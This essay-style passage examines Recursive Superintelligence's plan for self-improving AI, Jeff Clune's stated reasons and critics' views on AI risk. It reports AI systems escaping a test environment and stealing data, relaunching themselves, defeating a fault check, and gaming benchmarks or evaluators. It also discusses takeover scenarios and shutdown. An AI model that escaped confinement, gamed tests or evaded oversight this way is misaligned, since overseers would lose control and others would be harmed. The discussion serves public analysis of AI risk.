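Whether working in the open made the field safer depends on what other people copied, and it is easier to find people who copied the method than people who copied the safeguards. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is. Another follow-up, Hyperagents, removed one of the limits on the original system. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents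 can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself.

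## Recursive, the company founded in 2026 to build self-improving AI

Early in 2026, Jeff Clune, Tim Rocktäschel and six other researchers founded Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) to build AI that improves itself. The company announced its plans on 13 May. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, but according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), it had fewer than 30 employees and no product. Greycroft and GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led the investment, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested.

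The chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. The other founders are Yuandong Tian, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Tim Shi and Alexey Dosovitskiy, who helped invent a widely used type of neural network for images. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, is an adviser. Clune, Dosovitskiy and Norvig all signed the extinction statement in 2023. According to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, four employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

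### The plan and the first results

Recursive's plan is close to Clune's 2019 programme but has far more funding. On its home page, the company repeats two of his arguments, one from evolution and one from the success of learned methods over hand-designed ones. It concludes that the fastest route to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. Recursive wants to automate AI research first and other sciences later. GV describes the first target as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs".

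Rocktäschel gave his own reason at the launch, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. He hopes to automate the scientific method to get past a point the novelist Stanisław Lem foresaw, when knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb.

Recursive published its first results in June, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system takes a target from a person, then proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks. One is a contest to train a small chat model in about five minutes to predict text as well as possible. In a talk with the same title, Socher (2026) said other people had brought the error score down to 0.93 and the system got it to 0.91 in a day or two. The system also cut about two seconds from the record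 time for training another small model and wrote faster code for Nvidia's chips.

Socher told his audience that this was not yet recursive self-improvement. He reserves the term for an AI that recognises its own shortcomings, has "full access over everything" that goes into building it, and uses that access to produce its next version. A system that improves somebody else's small model is doing automated research, which is a milestone on the way to recursive self-improvement.

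According to Amazon (2026), Recursive signed a $410 million agreement in July to run its research system on Amazon's cloud for several years. Recursive has also released Flint, a coding model that fits on a good laptop and that anyone may download and adapt. The company says in *Introducing Flint* that its research system, the Eureka Machine, contributed to nearly every part of the model.

That contribution included choosing the architecture. The Eureka Machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, of which 3 billion were active at each step. It tried other arrangements and settled on 40 billion with 2.5 billion active, which seemed likely to give the best mix of speed and coding skill. After training, it found a way to store the parameters less precisely, so that Flint needs less memory and loses at most 0.7 points on the company's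 tests. Recursive thus used automated architecture search, the first pillar of Clune's 2019 programme, to help design a product.

Outside criticism of Recursive has mostly been about whether its plan will work. Some researchers told the New York Times that people still have to supply the new ideas that drive AI forward (reprinted in The Star as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, 2026). In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a report for *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI. Yang says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is poor at judging its own results, so an open-ended algorithm might stall after the first loop.

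Recursive's record results only partly address Yang's point, because a computer can calculate the score on all three benchmarks. Even then, people had to check for cheating. Socher said his team had worked with Nvidia to make sure the system hadn't gamed the chip-code test. He also told the New York Times that the technology he has in mind will take years.

Clune told Schlak in July that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five, or by mid-2031. He compared the field to image generation in 2016, when the pictures were poor but the methods that would soon make them realistic were taking shape. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects faster progress. According to The Next Web, he gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human help.

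Clune's forecast is far more exact than anything in his 2019 paper, where he wrote only that a sudden jump was unlikely to come soon. The forecast covers the arrival of the technology but not how likely it is to end in disaster.

### Clune's three reasons

Clune wrote *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* for the many people who ask him that question. He says he has thought about it for more than a decade and lost sleep over it, and he tells readers who fear self-improving AI that "I am one of you". Judging by his CV, he has also acted on his concern. He chaired the AI trust and safety committee of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, from 2024 to 2025, and he sits on a group that advises the Canadian government on AI risks. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, gave him computing resources worth about 423,000 Canadian dollars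 for safety research.

Clune's first reason is that the benefits of superintelligence are likely to outweigh the risks. He thinks it could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to the natural world, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He made the same argument in 2019, but based it on technology's general record and allowed that this technology might be an exception.

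Clune has become specific about the benefits but not the risks. He calls the risks tremendous and says that open-ended algorithms can surprise people, but he doesn't describe a catastrophe. The essay doesn't mention human extinction or loss of control, both prominent in the 2024 consensus paper. He also gives no probability of catastrophe, so readers can't check how he weighed the risks against the benefits.

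The harm done by waiting is the most persuasive part of this argument, because Clune writes about parents whose children are dying of leukaemia now. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about three-quarters of one per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a smaller reduction. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much safer an extra year would make the technology, which Clune doesn't discuss.

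His second reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He argued in 2019 that people would take the fastest path to general AI whatever he did. But Anthropic, which is also trying to automate AI research, wrote in June that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that the world should have the option of slowing down (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

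In 2019, Clune asked those who worked on AI-generating algorithms to take safety seriously. In the essay, he puts more weight than he did then on the conclusion that careful people should build the technology. He says that it needs the best minds, "especially those who care about AI safety", and that he feels compelled to take part. A founder has influence that an outside critic lacks, since he can insist on a test or argue against a release. But he also brings talent and investment to the race, which may make Recursive's rivals hurry. Whether his presence makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger.

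The third reason is new. Clune argues that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by automatically finding a model's failures so that developers can fix them. He cites Rainbow Teaming, which Rocktäschel co-wrote, and two of his own projects, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play.

This reason has the best evidence, because the methods exist and find real faults. They miss some, as the second round of attacks on the retrained model in the Rainbow Teaming study showed. They also test a fixed model, whereas a self-improving system would keep producing new versions, each needing a fresh search. And researchers developed Rainbow Teaming without a company devoted to recursive self-improvement. This is a good reason to use open-ended algorithms in safety research, but it supports founding Recursive only if the company's other work leads to better safety tools than researchers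 could build without it.

One of the 2019 reasons, that society should know about the method so it can prepare, is missing. It would be a weak reason to start a company, especially one whose founders, according to Schlak, are guarded about their exact approach.

### The company's promises and the consensus paper

Clune promises that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment as we proceed" and will expand those efforts as needed when the technology becomes more powerful. On its home page, the company also promises to prioritise safety and says it must make sure the system helps humanity flourish. Neither statement includes a budget, a required test, a named person in charge or a condition for stopping.

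Recursive doesn't appear to have published a safety policy that would supply those details. Its website menu has entries for company news and job openings but none for safety. The company may well have internal rules, but outsiders can't hold it to them without being able to read them. By comparison, Schlak found an OpenAI job advertisement for a specialist in preventing the risks of self-improving systems, with a salary of up to $445,000.

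In the essay, Clune cites the consensus paper as evidence that he has long been concerned about safety. He accurately summarises it as a call for humanity to prioritise safety and be aware of the risks, but he leaves out everything in it that a government could enforce. The table compares the paper's main demands with the essay.

| Demand in the consensus paper | Clune's 2026 essay | Result |
|---|---|---|
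| Research on detecting dangerous abilities and failures earlier | Cites three methods and promises more work of this kind | Kept |
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Promises to prioritise safety, with no amount | Weakened |
| Detailed if-then commitments that outsiders can examine | Promises to expand safety work "as needed" | Weakened |
| A safety case showing that the risks are acceptable | States his belief that the benefits will outweigh the risks | Weakened |
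| Tests by regulators before the release of advanced systems | No mention | Not addressed |
| Registration of models, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers | No mention | Not addressed |
| Legal liability for foreseeable and preventable harm | No mention | Not addressed |
| Security strong enough to keep out hackers working for other states | No mention | Not addressed |
| Government powers to license and halt the most dangerous development | No mention | Not addressed |

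Much of this silence is excusable. Clune was explaining a career decision to the public and had no need to repeat laws he had already endorsed. Several of the paper's demands are for governments to carry out. Its spending target was for large technology companies, and Recursive isn't one. Its strictest measures apply to AI that could escape human control, which Recursive has not built. Releasing Flint doesn't conflict with the paper either, since Flint is a small model and the paper proposed sparing small, predictable models from heavy rules.

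The three weakened demands are harder to excuse, because a company can meet them without waiting for a law. If-then commitments would suit Recursive particularly well. For example, it could promise that if its system began to improve its own training without human direction, it would stop the system until outside experts had examined it. A promise to do more "as needed" is also conditional, but it lets the company decide when the need has arisen, at a time when stopping would be expensive.

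Recursive has announced a $410 million computing agreement, equal to nearly two-thirds of the money it raised at its launch, but no comparable figure for safety. Amazon describes the company's system as running experiments on "how to safely improve itself", so some of that computing may go to safety work. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether safety's share of the budget is close to a third.

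Clune may still want governments to have the power to halt AI development. Someone can believe that self-improving AI will come eventually and also want a way to delay it until it is safer. But the essay contains no indication of what he thinks would justify using that power, even though his own company is now among those it might affect.

### Socher's case against alarm

Critics of the race towards self-improving AI have focused on bigger companies, as *The MisAnthropic Statement* does on Anthropic. Their objection applies at least as strongly to Recursive, which was founded to build self-improving AI. But few critics have publicly attacked Recursive's approach to safety by name, and few have published replies to Clune's essay.

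Socher responded to the general fear of AI catastrophe at a *Fortune* conference in San Francisco on 7 December 2026. He dismissed "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios" that he said people sometimes disguise as research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, divides his case into three arguments about physical supplies, the market and the effects of a pause.

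Socher began with the story in which robots build factories that build more robots until the robots take over. He said such a factory would need supplies, just as a self-improving AI would need computing power, which people have to provide. He added that improvement comes by degrees rather than all at once, and that the people who write these scenarios imagine very inventive attackers but leave out inventive defenders.

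This is a fair reply to the robot story and a reason to expect a slower take-off than some people fear. It is a weaker reply to the dangers in the consensus paper, where an AI gains power through persuasion, money and hacking, because such an AI could use the existing supply chain without building its own. Schlak describes a case from July in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment, reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. No one discovered the break-in for several days.

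Socher also said that people at Recursive define the rewards and environments in which the AI improves itself, and that they believe this gives them enough control. That may describe the present system well, but it fits the company's ambitions poorly. In Clune's 2019 programme, the algorithm is supposed to invent the environments and rewards itself. GV describes a system that will write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. Socher's own definition of true recursive self-improvement also includes the AI changing its own training. Chen, Wang and Qu thought the safety stakes were highest for systems that set their own standard of improvement. As Recursive gets closer to its goal, the founders can expect less protection from having written the first set of rewards.

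Socher presented specification gaming as a real difficulty. If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give it full marks. If the company insists on real customers, the AI may hand out a $1,000 gift certificate for every good rating. He thinks capitalism will contain the problem, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a badly misaligned AI will turn it off.

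Lichtenberg notes that this assumes the AI can still be turned off. It also assumes that the owner notices the problem and pays for the damage. A flood of gift certificates would soon show up in the accounts, but an AI that had learned to look good to its evaluators, like the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, might make money for years without the owner noticing a problem. Other failures would harm outsiders without reducing the owner's profits, which is why the consensus paper called for legal liability. Socher himself made an exception for hacking, calling it a "major issue" that an AI told to hack will keep getting better at it.

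Finally, he argued that a general pause would be "self-serving to the folks currently at the very top of the race", because if everyone slows down equally, the leaders stay in front. He said that other countries would not slow down until they were ahead, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. Some people with no stake in Recursive agree that a pause is unrealistic. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and he doubted that Anthropic sincerely wanted one.

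Socher is right that a pause could protect the leaders, but a start-up trying to catch them has an equally obvious interest in opposing one. Since both sides have a motive, the question is whether a pause would reduce the danger. Socher's objection also doesn't apply to the automatic rules that Clune and his co-authors proposed in 2024. Those rules depend on a system's abilities, so they would restrain the leaders first, and a company further behind could use the time to catch up.

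A fourth argument appears in the introduction to an interview, where Thought Economics summarises Socher as believing that several superintelligences would drive the net risk of catastrophe towards zero, presumably because each would keep the others in check. Eiras, Foerster and their co-authors had hoped for something similar from wide access to general AI. Rival systems might stop one of them from seizing power, but they would not prevent the gradual loss of control that the consensus paper describes, because competition drives it.

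Socher and Clune run the company together but disagree about the risks of AI. Both expect enormous benefits and doubt that anyone can prevent self-improving AI, but Socher treats the doomsday scenarios as mostly fantasy, whereas Clune says he takes the risks of superintelligence "extremely seriously" and feels deep empathy for those who worry. In his essay, Clune doesn't appeal to supply chains or the profit motive, or claim that the company already has enough control. He offers his own concern as a reason to trust him with the work.

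They would probably also draw different lessons from Flint, a small coding assistant that anyone can now inspect. Socher hopes that publishing the model will calm people's fears by showing them what the company has made. But few people were afraid of the model itself. The fears are about the process that produced it, and Clune warned in 2019 that such a process could take off suddenly.

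## What prompted the changes, and who did not change

Jeff Clune had published his fear of runaway AI by 2019, so later events cannot have caused it. In his 2026 essay, he says he has thought about the problem for more than a decade. The changes to explain came after 2019. By 2023 Clune saw mainstream AI as a danger too, and he was asking governments to act and addressing the public as well as his colleagues. Kenneth Stanley left AI research partly out of fear and then came back. By July 2026 Adrien Ecoffet and Edward Hughes wanted the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research, which neither had asked for in his earlier papers.

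None of them seems to have published a full account of what changed his mind and when, so any explanation has to rest mostly on dates, which can rule out a cause more easily than prove one.

### The progress of language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, eleven weeks before the extinction statement. If these models prompted the change, researchers who had thought mainstream AI fairly safe should have started worrying about it around then and mentioned what the models could do in their warnings. Clune fits both predictions. In 2019 he saw no danger of a sudden jump from a program that generates text. The consensus paper he co-wrote in October 2023 begins with the progress since GPT-2 and treats the large models as the threat.

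Clune comes closest to naming a cause in that paper, though he wrote it with more than twenty co-authors. He was also using the models himself. By June 2023, OMNI had partly answered the question of which environments are worth generating, which he had left open in 2019. This very likely made him think general AI was closer, but that is an inference.

Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the release of ChatGPT also significantly affected how other AI researchers saw progress towards human-level AI, according to an earlier survey of thousands of them.

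Better models also explain the July 2026 appeal, and in this case the reason is documented, because *Pacing the Frontier* is about the speed of automated research. But researchers can respond to better models in different ways. In 2024, such models had persuaded Hughes, Rocktäschel and their co-authors that open-ended AI was nearly within reach, and the group was mostly excited about it.

### Time at OpenAI

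Clune and Stanley joined OpenAI in 2020, and Lehman and Ecoffet also worked there. Staff could see language models improve before the public did, and they had colleagues who took general AI seriously. If working there changed the four men's views, they would probably have become concerned after they arrived, and sooner than researchers elsewhere.

Moving to OpenAI does not explain why Clune and Lehman became concerned about AI safety, since both wrote about it in 2019, when they worked at Uber. Their paper with Ecoffet on controlling open-ended AI came out within months of Clune's move, too soon for OpenAI to be a likely source of its ideas. Researchers elsewhere were also concerned. Schaul signed the extinction statement while at Google DeepMind, and Foerster signed it while at Oxford.

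Working at OpenAI better explains the change in Stanley, who left in 2022. If he remembers his reasons for giving up AI research correctly, his worry probably began before ChatGPT came out and before Hinton spoke up, so neither can have caused it. His time at OpenAI may have mattered mainly because it gave him an early look at the language models that preceded ChatGPT, but he hasn't said that he was reacting to them.

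### Hinton, Bengio and the cost of speaking

Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to talk freely about the dangers of AI, and the extinction statement followed four weeks later. The two men could have influenced open-endedness researchers either by persuading them or by making it respectable to say what they already thought.

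Respectability is the better explanation for Clune's signature, and the only proposed cause that he had described in advance. In 2019 he said that raising these dangers was risky for his career, but in 2023 he could do so alongside two Turing Award winners. The Center for AI Safety wrote the statement for people in his position. The preamble, about the difficulty of speaking up, was more than twice as long as the statement itself, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

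A lower risk in speaking out might also explain why he began to ask for laws, since he could have wanted them in 2019 but thought it unwise to say so. It does not explain his new view of mainstream AI well, because he had already taken the professional risk of publishing ten paragraphs about disaster, in which he described mainstream AI as the safer route.

Hinton and Bengio may also have persuaded some people. Both have said that the progress of language models changed their own minds, so the models would be the underlying cause even in those cases.

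### Surprises in their own experiments

Clune and Lehman have spent years collecting cases of AI systems getting around their makers' intentions, and Clune cited such surprises in 2019 as a reason for concern. Their own experiments probably didn't cause the later changes in their views, because none of the known surprises happened shortly before 2023. The 2018 collection presented the creatures that fell over instead of walking as a funny story. The AI Scientist didn't start relaunching itself until 2024, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendant defeated its fault check in 2025.

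The influence may have run in the opposite direction. Charles Ofria's story of digital organisms that stopped replicating whenever he tested them is the same in the 2018 and 2026 collections, but readers in 2026 would think of different AI when they heard it.

### Founding or joining a company

Someone with a stake in building powerful AI has a reason to emphasize its benefits, call it inevitable and say little about government powers to stop it. Clune's 2026 essay fits this pattern, as does Stanley's silence about his fears since he turned to Lila. Neither man has cited business interests as a reason, though few people would.

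Clune was already arguing from benefit and inevitability in 2019, before he joined Recursive, so he can't have got the idea from working there. His position at the company is a plausible reason for leaving out the legal demands he had endorsed in *Science*, though he may have left them out because he was explaining a career decision. Hughes signed *Pacing the Frontier* as chief scientist of Inherent, so a job at an AI company doesn't compel silence.

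### Julian Togelius and the word "intelligence"

Researchers who lived through the same events but weren't alarmed by them provide another test of what prompted the changes. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, lists open-endedness among his research interests on his homepage. He is best known for AI that plays video games and designs new content for them, much as POET does with obstacle courses.

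In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Togelius (2023) wrote in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that "there is no credible existential threat from AI". He attributed the fear to overactive imaginations, encouraged by companies that would gain if regulation shut out their competitors. In April 2023, three weeks after GPT-4 came out, he had explained his reasoning by asking whether the video game *Elden Ring* might wipe out humanity. He pointed out that the game takes up about 50 gigabytes, nobody fully understands how it works, it can write to a player's hard drive and connect to the internet, and it is full of violence, yet no one is afraid of it. Togelius thought people feared GPT-4's successors only because they called them intelligent, a word that lets a writer go from abilities a program has to ones it doesn't. Without that word, he argued,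 the writer would have to specify which program can improve itself, trick people or want anything.

Togelius also doubted that intelligence is a quantity like mass, which an object can have in any amount. He suggested it might be more like funniness. People can roughly rank jokes from one to ten, but it is hard to imagine a joke that scores a hundred. He also saw no reason to think human intelligence superior overall, since chimpanzees beat people at some tests of short-term memory and certain members of the crow family are better than people at remembering places. He thought someone with ten times the speed of thought and memory of the cleverest living person would ace an IQ test and program very well, but he didn't believe such a person could take over the world.

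His demand for details was fair, and the consensus paper partly met it six months later. Its scenario of an AI that wins trust, acquires money and breaks into computers barely depends on the word "intelligence". His claim about existing software has become harder to defend. He said he knew of no AI system that had goals, could modify itself and could spread over the internet, except in senses that also applied to the video game *Elden Ring*. Since then, the Darwin Gödel Machine has rewritten its own code, and OpenAI's agents have reached the internet without permission.

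The comparison with animals also weakens his argument. A crow's excellent memory doesn't let it stop people from cutting down its forest. People have power over crows because of some combination of abilities, and a machine with a better combination could have power over people, whether or not anyone can rank people and machines on a single scale.

Togelius is more persuasive on regulation. Governments can control nuclear weapons because making them takes uranium, special centrifuges and billions of dollars. AI runs on ordinary computers, and its methods keep changing. If governments restricted models above a certain size, he expected researchers to get the same results some other way, for example with many small models that communicate. Effective rules would require officials to monitor everyone's phones and laptops.

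This objection only slightly weakens the case for the consensus paper's rules on the largest models, because those models need data centres that are hard to hide. But it is a serious problem for anyone who fears the sudden jump Clune described in 2019, which would need no extra computing power.

### What worries Togelius now

Togelius has since become alarmed, though not about extinction. In December 2025, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, he heard panellists describe how they would replace people at every level of science. He stood up and told them it was evil. In *Making AI Political* (Togelius, 2025), he welcomes "weak" automation, in which people keep important roles, and opposes "strong" automation, which makes them redundant. He thinks adding to human knowledge is the most meaningful thing people can do, and that the panellists would take it away from the next generation.

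Several people thanked him afterwards, and most of those he spoke to said he had expressed worries they already had. More than two years after the extinction statement, these researchers had kept their worries to themselves until someone else voiced them. That supports the idea that public silence is a poor guide to what researchers think.

Later that month Togelius argued that elected politicians should settle what AI may do. He listed loss of human control over important parts of society as one of the issues, and suggested laws requiring human decision-makers in various roles. He also raised the possibility of forcing developers to open-source their strongest models, whereas in 2023 he had wanted to ban any attempt to regulate large models. He hadn't renounced the earlier post, which he recommended as further reading.

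In *Where we're at*, Togelius (2026) describes asking Claude Code in May to invent, carry out and write up a study in his style without help. Claude Code took about an hour. He found the paper boring but saw no major errors, and he thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at the conferences where he publishes. "I want to be wrong," he told his colleagues. He suggested ending anonymous submission to stop people from flooding those conferences with papers.

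Peter Mawhorter, another games researcher, replied with eighteen faults in the paper and its code. He then revealed that he had made up many of them, to show how much work it takes to check such a paper. The real faults included a reference to an article that doesn't exist, conclusions that the paper's own results contradicted, and impossible statistics. Togelius had missed them, so the experiment shows that AI could produce a paper that fools an expert on a quick reading. Such a paper need not be good to cause the flood he feared. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three of four papers by Carl, an AI system, had already passed double-blind review at another conference.

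He remains sceptical about general AI. In *AGI's ETA*, an undated notice from his university, NYU Tandon, he calls it a convenient fiction and sees a greater risk in people handing over so much of their thinking that little room remains for human excellence. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, he also points out that models able to write a playable game from one prompt failed when he tested them at playing games. This is good evidence that a model can have one ability and lack a related one, though such results go out of date quickly.

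### Jürgen Schmidhuber and the ants

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the original Gödel machine, has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s. His curious agents earn a reward when their predictions improve. They earn no reward for anything they can already predict, or for noise they can never learn to predict, so they keep looking for something new to learn. OMNI uses a closely related idea when it favors tasks on which an agent is making progress.

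Schmidhuber doesn't share Togelius's doubts about superintelligence. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber’s*, he predicts that AI will spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe, and that people won't be able to follow. He compares the present to when life emerged 3.5 billion years ago.

He expects people to survive because AI won't care much about them. In a 2017 interview with BCG, a consulting firm, he said superintelligent AIs would be interested mainly in one another, just as politicians are mostly interested in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He also said that people are cleverer than ants but haven't killed them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people.

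The comparison with ants is not very reassuring. Builders destroy ants' nests to make way for a road, without any ill will. Ants as a group survive because they are tiny, numerous and able to live almost anywhere, but many larger animals that were in people's way have died out. An AI pursuing the Earth's energy and materials could harm people even if it had no interest in them.

Schmidhuber expects to be safe because a superintelligence would have little interest in him. Stanley, by contrast, is reassured by the assumption that it would be interested in too many things to wreck civilisation. Neither has shown that a curious machine would leave people what they need to live.

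Schmidhuber also argues that a few big companies won't control AI. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth only $5 billion in ten years, so everyone will own cheap, powerful AI. He has also argued that anyone who uses a technology for harm faces opponents with the same technology. But the owners of the biggest data centres would still be ahead, as they would be with the free models that Foerster and his co-authors defended.

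### What a survey of experts can explain

Field studied why AI experts disagree about existential risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth in AI safety. They rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again.

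About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also found two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think the risks are overstated and someone can always switch off a misbehaving system, while people in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety research. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

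Field suggests that unfamiliarity may cause much of the scepticism, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read more about the risks. Most of the safety researchers came from a single safety fellowship, and because they were both well informed and worried, they would produce some of the correlation by themselves. The clusters also overlap. Since 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

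After the reading, opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The texts included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Only 87 people reached this stage of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Togelius has written about the intelligence explosion several times, and Stanley has debated the standard arguments at length, so unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain why open-endedness researchers disagree. Whether they see AI as a tool or an agent could explain the views of Togelius, who compares AI to Excel, and of Clune, but not those of Schmidhuber, who expects AI to have purposes of its own and isn't worried. A one-time survey also can't show why anyone's view changed.

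A comparison of what four of these researchers believe is more informative:

| Researcher | Could AI far surpass people? | Would it endanger humanity? | Automating research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clune | Yes | The risk is serious | Co-founded a company to do it |
| Stanley | Yes | It might, in a way few have considered | Leads a team working on it |
| Togelius | Doubts that the idea makes sense | Sees no credible threat of extinction | Opposes it if people become redundant |
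| Schmidhuber | Yes, and it will spread through the galaxy | Expects AI to be mostly uninterested in people | Proposed a self-improving program in 2003 |

Clune accepts the argument, but Togelius doesn't believe in superintelligence, and Schmidhuber doesn't believe it would do people much harm. The four researchers' work doesn't obviously explain these differences, since all of them have worked on machines that explore.

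Fear of extinction also does not predict who wants to hold back. Togelius dismisses that fear, but he objects to the goal that Clune is pursuing at Recursive and has responded to both of Clune's older reasons for pursuing it. When people at the conference told him that automated science was coming anyway, he called the argument "remarkably cowardly" and said that society decides how to use its technology. A panellist asked whether he would put the joy of research ahead of a cure for cancer. He replied that scientists would find the cure eventually, but that does not help people who will die of cancer before then.
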